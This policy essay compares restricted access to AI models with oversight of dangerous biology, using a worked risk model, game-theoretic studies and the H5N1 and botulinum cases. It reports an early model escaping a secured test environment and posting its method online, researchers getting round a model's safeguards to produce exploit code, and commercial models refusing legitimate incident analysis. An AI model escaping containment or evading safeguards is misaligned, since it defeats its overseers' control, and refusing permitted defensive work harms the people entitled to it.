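# Does restricting public access to AI models reduce risk or only delay it? Evidence from the oversight of dangerous biology

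## What restricting access means, for AI models and for dangerous biology

A company that trains an AI model decides who may use it. Most large developers let anyone with an account use their models, and some publish the model itself for anyone to download. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, a US developer, instead limited its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It had no plans to make the model generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the scheme, explains that it restricted access because the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had developed many working attacks on them without human guidance. People who maintain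 software can use that ability to find and fix flaws, but others can use it to break in.

The partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic chose to hold the model back, although its own policy on catastrophic risk did not require it to. Staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of the model.

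Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) estimated that many other developers would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an analysis of Anthropic's decision to restrict release, says that doing so "only buys time". The partners used that time to start repairing flaws, which may reduce the harm when similar models reach everyone. But restricting release may only delay the same harm by some months, or leave part of the risk with the company that holds the model.

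The one well-known precedent was GPT-2, a text generator whose full version OpenAI withheld in February 2019 because it feared that people would use it to produce convincing fake news. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts that the company then released larger and larger versions, and the full one in November. By then the feared harms had not appeared, and others had built alternatives. The engineer Chip Huyen said at the time that the staged release did little because the work was so easy to replicate. But the absence of harm over those nine months does not show whether the caution worked or the model was never dangerous. Developers afterwards settled on adding safeguards and releasing their models, until Mythos Preview. In that case, the evidence of danger was a list of real flaws in software that people depend on.

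### Levels of access

Between a model that only its makers can use and a model that anyone can copy there are two intermediate arrangements.

| Level | Who can use the model | Who can monitor them | Whether access can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and systems | The developer | Yes, by the developer's choice or a government's order |
| Trusted access | People and organisations that the developer or a government has approved | The developer, and each approved organisation for its own staff | Yes, user by user |
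| Hosted public service | Anyone with an account | The developer, as far as it keeps records | Yes, for one user or for all |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model | No one | No |

"Public access" covers the last two rows, and they differ more from each other than the shared name suggests.

Developers use every model internally first, whether or not they later release it, and outsiders usually know little about that use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists, among the work still to do, secure infrastructure to alert outside authorities to internal deployments that cross regulatory thresholds. Governments can already intervene in a cruder way. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government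 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the order covered the company's own foreign employees.

Trusted access can be narrow or wide. A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) set out a plan to give access to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, with less restricted models for those who verify more about themselves. The terms are stricter for biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks an organisation to verify its identity and show a research purpose that fits its mission. The organisation must also report any suspected unauthorised access within 24 hours, and OpenAI may suspend the organisation's access at OpenAI's sole discretion.

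These arrangements have gaps. OpenAI says it may know less about who is using its models and why when requests come through another company's platform, and it may limit its more permissive models where customers want no record kept. Just Security reports that at least one group gained access to Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors. Restricting access also requires someone to choose the approved users. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes AI companies as a new centre of power in cybersecurity because they help decide which defenders get the best tools. The US government is also involved in these decisions. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that OpenAI received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

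In a hosted public service, the model stays on computers run by the developer or its cloud partners, and the developer can put a filter between the model and its users. Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview, has the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5 but different safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older and weaker model. The public can therefore have access to a model without having access to everything it can do, so one set of trained parameters can be both "released" and "withheld". The arrangement continues with Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations through verification programmes, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

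A developer can also withdraw a hosted model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it responded to the June order by switching both models off for everyone. Access returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A developer can keep this power to withdraw a model even as its monitoring weakens. Anthropic at first kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a later system for businesses that keeps the data in cloud storage the customer controls and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer.

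None of this applies to an open-weight model, because anyone who has the file containing its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, can run the model, alter it and pass it on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how people can disable a model's safeguards by retraining it on harmful examples. Developers are trying to make models that resist this. OpenAI reported that deliberately corrupted versions of its open-weight gpt-oss models still did not reach its thresholds for high capability. That may not hold for stronger models, and nobody yet has a reliable way to measure how well such protections withstand real attackers.

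### Dual use, and why biology is the usual comparison

The Mythos system card calls the model's hacking skills "dual-use", a term with a long history in the life sciences. Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results can be used for both good and harm. The US National Institutes of Health's *FAQs on the U.S. Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences* (2014) notes that much of the life sciences fits this description, so a rule covering all of it would be far too broad.

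Officials therefore use a narrower category, dual-use research of concern (DURC). *Dual-Use Research* defines this as research that, on current understanding, can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that could be misapplied directly, without much further invention. The threat must also be significant, with broad consequences for public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The US government narrowed the category again in its March 2012 policy, which covered 15 pathogens and toxins and seven categories of experiment.

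Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that AI developers and governments should draw on experience with overseeing dangerous biology, including the cases where earlier recommendations proved insufficient. Those cases are a large part of what makes the experience valuable. Scientists and officials have spent decades deciding who may do dangerous work, hold dangerous material and publish dangerous results, long enough to see some of those decisions go wrong, while AI has at most a few years of comparable history.

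Pannu and colleagues point to an important limit of the comparison. A list of named pathogens works reasonably well for controlling physical organisms but badly for judging what an AI model can do, because the worrying capability may concern something that is not yet on any list. Cybersecurity also differs from biology. Just Security observes that software makers can use AI to repair flaws almost as readily as attackers can use it to exploit them, and warns that other kinds of risk may need a different response.

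With those cautions, each AI restriction has a rough counterpart in biology.

Keeping a model's weights unpublished resembles withholding a scientific paper, since no one can recall either once it is out. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) still relies partly on this kind of control. It lists disclosure to journal publishers before submission among the possible safeguards and suggests that editors consider stricter review for some manuscripts. But a paper needs a reader who can understand it and carry out the method, while a downloaded model can explain its own answers and carry out software tasks itself.

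Trusted access resembles US controls on select agents, which are certain pathogens and toxins that only registered laboratories and vetted people may legally hold. (The *United States Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use* (2013) names the select agent rules as a separate layer alongside the review of dual use research of concern.) Trusted access to a hosted model is stronger in one respect, because the developer keeps the model and can end a user's access immediately, whereas an approved laboratory has the organism in its freezer.

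Internal use of an AI model resembles work inside a licensed laboratory because both involve something dangerous that already exists, and safety depends on the people and procedures around it. Biology has many such procedures. Under the 2026 policy, an institution that proposes work that could make a pathogen more dangerous must set up a review body of at least five members, and an independent body then advises the government agency that would fund the work. If federally funded work unexpectedly turns out to be prohibited, the scientist in charge must stop and report it within 24 hours.

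A publicly hosted AI model has no close counterpart in dangerous biology. The nearest is perhaps a company that makes DNA to order and screens each order first. The laboratory rules also don't extend to AI models as such. The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. It applies once a proposal would create or modify an actual organism.

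### What a restriction can do to risk

A restriction lowers total risk when it prevents harm that would otherwise have happened at some point. It can do this only where the restricted thing adds to what people could already do with other tools, an addition known as marginal risk. That addition may have been small in the case of the June suspension. The government acted on a report that Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested a range of weaker models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. If it is right, blocking this behaviour barely limited attackers, and the suspension also left defenders who were using Mythos 5 without it.

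The second possibility is that restricting access only delays the risk. One developer withholds a capability, a competitor reaches it some months later, and the public then faces the same risk it would have faced without the restriction. The value of the delay depends on whether anyone uses the time to prepare.

The third is displacement, in which the risk moves to another holder, place or sponsor. The 2026 biology policy is a clear example, because it is meant to prevent this. It bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, whether in the US or abroad. The term covers work that makes a biological agent more dangerous and could have significant negative consequences for society. Privately funded work is harder to control. Institutions that receive federal funds must report such work when others pay for it, but the policy states that stopping all of it would take new legislation.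 A laboratory that loses a federal grant and finds a private sponsor can continue the same experiments under less supervision.

With AI, the most direct form of displacement is that the developer still has the withheld model, along with whatever danger it poses there. Exposure to attack can also shift. According to Just Security, schools, hospitals and utilities outside the Mythos programme may move to services run by the few large companies inside it, so that much more would depend on those companies' defences. These outcomes can occur together. The April decision could have lowered the risk to a bank whose suppliers were partners, postponed it for a hospital with old software, and left Anthropic's own exposure unchanged.

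### Where the harm comes from

Whether restricting access reduces risk or only delays it depends a good deal on who or what would do the harm. Most people have in mind misuse by outsiders, such as a criminal with an account or a state that has stolen the weights. Limits on public access aim mainly to prevent such misuse.

Restricting public access does not prevent misuse by insiders. In biology, an insider is someone with access to the laboratory. For an AI model, it is an employee of the developer or, under trusted access, of any approved organisation, so each new partner adds insiders. OpenAI's biology terms therefore call for access reviews, background checks where appropriate and a named person who watches for insider threats.

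A pathogen can escape from a laboratory even when all the staff mean well. AI has accidents like this too, but it also has a kind that biology lacks, in which the model itself acts against its developer's wishes. The Mythos system card assesses this danger separately from weapons and hacking. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview the best-behaved model it had trained, by essentially every available measure. It still rated the risk from misaligned behaviour higher than for earlier models, though still very low, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. The Decoder describes one such occasion during internal use, when an early version escaped a secured test environment, reached the internet and posted details of how it had done so on public websites. Anthropic had foreseen this general kind of trouble. Before letting staff use the model widely in February,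 it held a 24-hour review, its first for this purpose, to gain assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems.

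## When a delay lowers total risk and when it only moves it

A developer that holds a model back for six months may prevent some harm or only delay it by six months. The outcome depends largely on whether defences improve, what happens inside the developer, and what rivals do during those months.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose that once the public has a certain model, people use it to cause serious harm at an expected rate of 0.4% a month. Suppose also that defences, such as repaired software and better screening, halve that rate every 12 months.

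If the developer releases the model immediately, the rate is 0.4% a month at the start, 0.2% after a year and 0.1% after two. The first year adds about 3.5 percentage points of expected harm, the second 1.7, and each later year half as much as the one before. The total approaches 6.9%.

Suppose the developer waits six months. If defences improve over time regardless of who has the model, the risk has fallen to 0.28% a month by release day, and the total from then on is 4.9%. The delay has permanently removed the 2.0 percentage points of risk from the six most dangerous months.

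But defences may improve only once the public has the model. A hospital may not replace its old software until it or its neighbours come under attack. In that case the rate on release day is still 0.4% and the total is still 6.9%, because the delay only moves the same risk six months later.

A withheld model also still poses risks inside the developer. The developer would keep a copy after a release too, so only the extra internal risk caused by withholding counts. Over six months, the gain of 2.0 points disappears if withholding adds an internal risk of more than about 0.34% a month. A commentary in Lawfare warns that rules aimed at public deployment can miss risks inside the developer.

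One formula covers all these cases:

Total = (r × h ÷ 0.693) × 2^(−s × d ÷ h) + i × D

Here r is the monthly rate of misuse at the start, h is the number of months defences take to halve it, and 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. D is the number of months the developer withholds the model, and i is the extra monthly risk inside the developer. d is the number of months until the public gets an equal model from any source, and s is the share of normal defensive progress made in those months. s is 1 if defences improve at their normal rate whether or not the public has the model, and 0 if they don't improve until it does.

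If a developer withholds a model for six months and no rival releases an equal one, public access is delayed by the full six months. If a rival releases an equal model after two months, the delay is only two months, however long the first developer withholds its own. The remaining four months of withholding prevent no misuse, but the extra internal risk continues.

| Six-month delay | Misuse after release | Gain over immediate release | Extra internal risk that cancels the gain |
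|---|---|---|---|
| Defences follow the calendar | 4.9% | 2.0 points | 0.34% a month |
| Half of normal progress happens before release | 5.8% | 1.1 points | 0.18% a month |
| Defences wait for public access | 6.9% | None | Any at all |
| Defences follow the calendar, but a rival releases an equal model after two months | 6.2% | 0.8 points | 0.13% a month |

The formula also suggests that, with calendar defences and no rival, another month of waiting is worthwhile as long as the misuse rate after release would be higher than the extra internal rate from withholding. If withholding adds 0.1% a month, the best delay is two years. If it adds 0.2%, the best delay is one year, and at 0.4% or more the developer should release at once. These figures leave out the good the public would have done with the model in the meantime, and counting it would shorten the delays.

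### What a release adds to existing tools

The 0.4% should count only the misuse that the model makes possible. Suppose other tools would already have allowed three quarters of that misuse. The model's share is then 0.1% a month, and a six-month delay lowers the risk of misuse by 0.5 percentage points instead of 2.0. An extra internal risk of 0.08% a month is enough to cancel that reduction.

Researchers estimate a release's marginal risk through what the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without a model's help. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept this approach but find that most evaluations still do not make this comparison systematically.

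The main objection is that the baseline moves. If each developer compares its new model only with the last one released, every increase in risk can look small. But if each release made serious misuse 5% more likely than the one before it, fifteen releases would more than double the risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a "slippery slope" and adds that a closed model is a poor baseline for an open-weight one, because the developer of a closed model can still withdraw it.

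A fixed baseline, such as what people could do before any of these models existed, avoids this. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers also review the cumulative trend periodically. In their framework, how much risk is tolerable depends on how well a society can withstand and recover from harm, so the same model could be acceptable in one year and unacceptable in another. Marginal risk is still the right measure of what a particular restriction achieves, but it can't be used to judge whether total risk has become too high.

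### How capabilities spread

How long a developer's lead lasts depends largely on cost. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes training as a two-step process in which money buys computation and algorithms turn it into performance. The computation that a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, while better algorithms for image recognition halved the computation needed for a fixed result every nine months. Together these trends halve the cost of a fixed result about every six and a half months. This is consistent with the fall in the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

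Cheaper training lets more people reach a given level of performance, and it lets the biggest spenders reach a higher level than before. Pilz and colleagues call these the access effect and the performance effect. Because of them, the biggest spenders usually discover a dangerous capability first and others reach it later. The lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and the release of the first open-weight model that matches it. Measures to limit the harm have to take effect before the capability reaches people who would misuse it.

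This account has exceptions, several of which Pilz and colleagues raise. If a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief copies them, nobody else needs to pay for training and the lead ends at once. Some dangerous capabilities may also come from small specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3, a language model from the same year. A better model also does not always bring a better defence. In biology, even a very capable model might not find a cure for something that a weaker model helped to design.

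AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer", when people know what malicious users will soon be able to do and can prepare. She argues against trying to stop the spread indefinitely. A rule about the most advanced models can be updated as they get bigger, but a terrorist needs only a fixed level of ability, and the cost of that level keeps falling. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. A permanent ban would have to cover more and more people and would become less effective over time.

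Nuclear weapons are the usual counterexample, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that limiting their spread took treaties, inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Enforcement was possible only because the weapons need enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had kept shrinking.

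According to Toner, developers can lengthen the buffer by holding back new capabilities for a limited time, or researchers can lengthen it by forecasting those capabilities sooner, so that preparation starts earlier. Forecasting does not restrict anyone's access. Many of the preparations Toner lists do not require AI, including training the operators of power and water systems, planning for recovery after a large cyberattack, and stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also calls adaptation a crucial complement to limits on the models.

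The buffer may be too short, as Toner largely concedes. A new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, or several threats could arrive at once. Toner also excludes the danger of AI systems taking control, because people have no experience of adapting to that. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, add that part of the buffer can pass before anyone outside the developer knows it has begun. At the time, government institutes tested models only before external release and could not track what developers used internally. If AI systems speed up research inside a company, its AI capabilities may grow faster than anyone can write rules or build safeguards.

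### Delay until defences exist

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, planned for a much longer delay. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), he predicted that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people could get the information needed to start a pandemic. He proposed restricting that information, and the materials, until reliable ways of containing a pandemic virus are available throughout the world, rather than until a set date.

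Esvelt proposes to gain time with a treaty against research that identifies viruses able to cause pandemics, with liability and insurance for catastrophic outcomes, and with screening of all synthetic DNA orders. Meanwhile, governments would set up routine genetic sequencing to detect any fast-spreading biological threat. They would also provide essential workers with better protective equipment, strengthen supply chains and install lights that kill germs in shared air.

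The plan relies on differences between possible attackers. Powerful states have little use for a weapon that spreads slowly and kills indiscriminately. Esvelt worries most about extremists who want mass death for its own sake, few of whom could do original research. Most would depend on published work, so withholding a discovery would hinder them more than it would a state laboratory. Advances in biology have also spread slowly. By Esvelt's account, a typical advance takes about a year to reach other laboratories, five years to reach undergraduates and 12 to 13 to reach high-school students. Anthropic expected its competitors to match Mythos Preview in 6 to 12 months.

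Withholding knowledge does not build any defences. Somebody has to pay for the equipment, the sequencing and the lights, and a delay with no fixed end puts little pressure on anyone to do so. In the worked example, if defences took ten years instead of one to halve the rate of misuse, the expected total would be about 69%, and a six-month delay would reduce it by only 2.4 percentage points.

### Whom the delay holds back

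The example treats misuse as one stream and assumes everyone gets the model on the same day. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) drops that assumption. Under a restriction, everyone shut out looks for a substitute, such as a foreign model, stolen weights or access bought through an intermediary. A state agency or a rich criminal group may find one sooner than a small hospital, in which case the restriction delays the hospital more than the attacker.

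Commey's formal model gives each group a constant chance of finding a substitute. In the baseline case, well-resourced attackers take 1.05 years on average to find one, and defenders take 1.43. These figures, like all the model's inputs, are assumptions. Whenever attackers find substitutes faster than defenders, the restriction gives attackers an advantage in access.

Releasing the model helps a group only if that group would otherwise still lack a substitute. At the baseline rates, the chance of still lacking one after a year is 39% for a well-resourced attacker and 50% for a defender. If the model is equally useful to both, release therefore helps the defender more. But opportunistic attackers have few other sources, so release gives them almost the model's full value. Someone who fears states and organised crime will therefore tend to see less benefit in a restriction than someone who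 fears many casual attackers.

Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs and counted how often each came out best:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Access for selected defenders first, then public release | 31.3% |
| Continued control by the developer | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

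Commey stresses that these shares are not probabilities. They also depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Continued control was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones. The direction of the effects is more informative than the shares themselves. Continued control was best in 2.5% of combinations where opportunistic misuse was mildest and in 38.2% where it was most severe. It also did better when well-resourced attackers were slow to find substitutes.

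Restrictions on AI models can hinder defenders. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's staff asked commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused because the records contained real attack material, so the staff finished the work with an open-weight model on their own computers. This is only one case, and nobody has measured how often such refusals happen. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues more broadly that the limits on Mythos are excessive and likely to harm security in the long run.

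The top ranking of open weights with safeguards depends on a doubtful assumption. The baseline assumes that safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, even though skilled attackers can remove them. But Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can strip out the safeguards and publish the altered model for everyone else to download. If that happens soon after release, casual attackers no longer need any skill, and the policy loses much of its advantage over continued control. Commey did vary the figure from 30% to 85% in the main comparison. But nobody has measured how long each group needs to find a substitute, and without that measurement Commey's model can only show which facts would settle the question.

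### Giving defenders the model first

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at the policy of giving a model to defenders before everyone else. It treats the policy as a game in which the developer first chooses how long only defenders will have the new model. A defender and an attacker then race over the same software flaws in week-long rounds, each attempting one step per round. A player with a better AI model is more likely to succeed at each step.

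An attacker only has to find a flaw and work out how to exploit it, while a defender must find the flaw, write a repair, test it, send it out, and then wait about nine weeks for users to install it. With the paper's estimates for Mythos Preview, an attacker working on one flaw needs about seven weeks on average, and a defender needs about ten before users install the repair. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, it needs nearly twelve weeks, and the defender usually finishes first.

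Equal access to better models therefore did little to help the defender. When both sides moved from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks in the game rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's losses barely changed. Withholding a model from both sides did not help either, because it gave the defender no lead. The best policy for Mythos Preview was to give it to the defender about 168 days early, which cut the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27.

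To test this, Landolt and colleagues randomly varied their estimates of what the models can do, making 150 draws for each of four successive upgrades from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. Early release to defenders was the developer's best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on the upgrade.

That range is narrower than the real uncertainty, because the draws varied only the models' abilities. GPT-5.1 produced the ability estimates by simulating five security experts, using published test results. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on what a delay costs a developer, so they chose a value at which a window of intermediate length was best in a simplified version of the game. They report that early release stayed best for Mythos Preview across the costs they examined, but the length of the window is less certain. The 168 days assume two flaws, and with one flaw the best window was about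 half as long.

The game also assumes that the developer counts the defender's losses as its own. A company that bears only part of the damage might choose a shorter window. The game leaves out rivals and assumes that attackers cannot steal the new model or get it from an approved user. In reality, at least one group got into Mythos without permission.

Commey's model gives the probability that a defender puts protection in place before public release and before an attacker finds a substitute. With the baseline figures, a six-month delay succeeds about 60% of the time. If defenders need two years on average and attackers find a substitute in three months, even a one-year delay succeeds only 11% of the time, and lengthening it barely helps. So a developer can say little about the value of a six-month head start until it knows how fast its partners can deploy repairs.

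Giving defenders early access can also create risk later. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a summer 2026 essay mainly about the gap between internal and public models, considers always keeping the public a step behind so that defenders always have the better model. It grants that this might be the best way to limit catastrophic misuse, but argues that it would be expensive and hard to sustain. If the policy broke down, for example through a theft or a rival's release, the public would get several steps of progress at once, and society might be less prepared than if that progress had come gradually. The essay tentatively judges delay good for near-term misuse, unclear in the medium term and probably bad in the long term.

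In the worked example, a six-month delay with calendar defences lowers the misuse rate on release day by 29%. If the sudden jump then raised that lower rate by more than 41%, the delay would increase total harm. A developer can make the jump smaller by releasing weaker versions along the way, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but each one also gives attackers something to use.

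## Restricting publication of dangerous biology

Scientists who make a dangerous discovery, much like developers of a dangerous AI model, can publish it, withhold it, or share it first with people who could use it for defence. Scientists withheld parts of one discovery in 2011 without an agreed condition for release, and parts of another in 2013 until a treatment was available.

### The bird flu papers

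By 2011 two research groups had separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one group, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Doctors had recorded only about 600 human infections with H5N1, but more than half of those patients had died. The virus rarely passed between people, and before these experiments nobody had known whether it could evolve to spread easily among mammals.

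The US government had paid for both projects. When the groups sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, whether the journals should publish them. The board grew out of the 2004 Fink report, a National Research Council study of how terrorists might misuse biotechnology. According to Gillum, Knight and Vogel's *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (2025), the report recommended ways to review "experiments of concern", and the board later helped establish the category of dual-use research of concern.

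In its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the NSABB valued the experiments as a warning that H5N1 could cause a pandemic, but feared that the details would allow others to make the virus. It therefore recommended that the journals publish the findings without those details. The researchers received this advice on 1 December 2011, and officials announced it on 20 December. Fouchier's group "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper, according to *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The advice was not binding, but both journals held off publishing.

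The researchers then went further than the board had asked. On 20 January 2012, a group of 39 flu scientists, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days while governments and scientists discussed them. The pause lasted just over a year.

Publishing without the details would have worked only if public health officials and vaccine researchers could still get them. According to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, Science and Nature had agreed in principle to cut the papers, but only if the US government developed a way to share the missing parts. The government had not developed a system for this by the end of March, when the board was still calling for one and noting that many of the obstacles were legal. Anthropic had such an arrangement on the day it announced Mythos Preview, because its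 partners could already use the model.

In February, Kawaoka and Fouchier presented further data at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva, where participants favoured full publication. The two researchers revised their papers, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some changes.

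The majority had concluded that the revised papers would not help anyone misuse the research in the near term, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New evidence about H5N1 in the wild also suggested that the findings could help officials watch for dangerous strains. The majority also worried that other countries would stop sharing information if the United States appeared to be hiding some.

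The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse, and that existing surveillance was too weak to catch a dangerous strain before it spread, so the benefits of publishing it would not come soon. One of them, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained afterwards that the organisers had biased the meeting towards publication.

The only legal barrier was a Dutch export licence. The Dutch government held that European export controls on dual-use goods covered Fouchier's manuscript, so he needed a licence to send it to a journal abroad. He objected but applied, and the government granted the licence on 27 April 2012. A Dutch court agreed in 2013 that he had needed one. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether he had.

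| What the scientists held back | From | Until | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kawaoka's full paper | 1 December 2011 | 2 May 2012 | 5 months |
| Fouchier's full paper | 1 December 2011 | 22 June 2012 | Nearly 7 months |
| Further experiments of this kind | 20 January 2012 | 23 January 2013 | 12 months |

Ordinary editing would have taken up some of the first two periods anyway. Most of the work in those months was on rules and wording. The researchers clarified their papers, and the US government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern the day before the board reversed itself, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. Nobody made release depend on a vaccine, a drug or better surveillance. The editor of *Science*, Bruce Alberts, had pointed out in December that antivirals and some candidate vaccines worked against the altered virus.

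The delay had some value because it allowed a better-informed decision. But it ended because the board changed its mind about the danger, and people outside the two laboratories were hardly better protected in June than in December.

### The botulinum toxin

In October 2013 Stephen Arnon and Jason Barash of the California Department of Public Health reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin, the first in about 40 years. They found it in a sample from a baby with botulism. Botulinum toxin is among the most poisonous substances known, and the antitoxin they tried did not stop the new type. They published the discovery but withheld the gene sequence until doctors had an effective treatment.

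Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the sequence 14 months later, on 11 December 2014. By then, a team that included the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had found in early tests that an existing antitoxin worked. Both agencies confirmed to CIDRAP that the FDA knew of these results when it released the sequence. So the condition had been met, though the public could not check the evidence until the team's paper appeared in June 2015.

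This is weaker evidence for a delay tied to a defence than it appears, because the antitoxin that worked had received its US licence in March 2013, seven months before the California team published. Researchers only had to test it against the new toxin, and for that they needed the bacterium that produced the toxin.

Arnon's laboratory had the bacterium and was slow to share it. NPR (2014) reported that for two years he ignored requests from federal officials who wanted to test vaccines and antitoxins. In GBH's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014), a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory said he wished his laboratory had received the information two and a half years earlier. The CDC finished its tests eight months after he said this. If it had received the bacterium in 2012, it might have finished them before the first paper came out, and there would have been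 little reason to keep the sequence secret.

The two sides also disagreed about who had decided on secrecy. Medical Xpress (2013) reported that Arnon told a newspaper federal advice on the risks of publishing the sequence had been clear. A later *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* stated that the government had neither approved the paper nor recommended withholding anything. The California department said it had seen no immediate threat and had chosen to proceed carefully.

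In 2015, Paul Keim, a geneticist and former chair of the advisory board, praised the scientists for noticing the danger and the journal for publishing the warning without the sequence. But he thought vetted laboratories should have received the bacterium sooner, perhaps even before publication, and the sequence under a confidentiality agreement. Other scientists eventually had to work out the sequence themselves. Keim suggested that a neutral third party hold such data, or that secrecy expire on a fixed date, to stop researchers from using secrecy against their competitors.

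Two cases are too few to show whether conditional delays work better in general, and these two differed in more than the condition. The toxin had an obvious defence that one laboratory could test in months. For H5N1, the dissenters objected that surveillance was weak, and a condition based on that objection might have taken many years to meet. The toxin case still suggests that a condition helps only if the people who must meet it have what they need. Everyone knew when secrecy could end, but for a long time only the laboratory that wanted the secrecy had the means to end it.

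### Whether review at publication comes too late

When the board first read the H5N1 papers, the altered viruses were already in laboratory freezers in Rotterdam and Madison, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta that September. Withholding the papers could not prevent an accident or a theft at either laboratory. The board concluded that officials should deal with such risks early in a project rather than after the work is done, "let alone when a manuscript is ready for publication".

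This criticism is right for H5N1. Both groups had set out to learn whether the virus could spread between mammals, so a reviewer could have seen the danger in the research plan. The US government later paused funding for some experiments of this type, in 2014.

Other dangerous results surprise the people who produce them. In 2001 Australian scientists who wanted a contraceptive to control wild mice reported that they had accidentally made a form of mousepox that killed even many vaccinated mice. Their work raised the fear that someone could do the same to smallpox. They took advice on whether to publish and went ahead, partly to warn others. In cases like this, the first chance to restrict anything comes after the discovery. Reviewers would probably have approved a project on mouse contraception, and no review of research plans would have caught a toxin in a sick baby's sample.

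Scientists deliberately rebuilt the 1918 flu virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. When they were about to publish in 2005, US officials asked the advisory board for a rapid review. The board unanimously supported publication because it judged that the knowledge would help researchers prepare for the next pandemic.

Nobody has publicly linked an attack to the mousepox, 1918 or H5N1 papers. That is weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because biological attacks are rare and a state programme could use a paper in secret.

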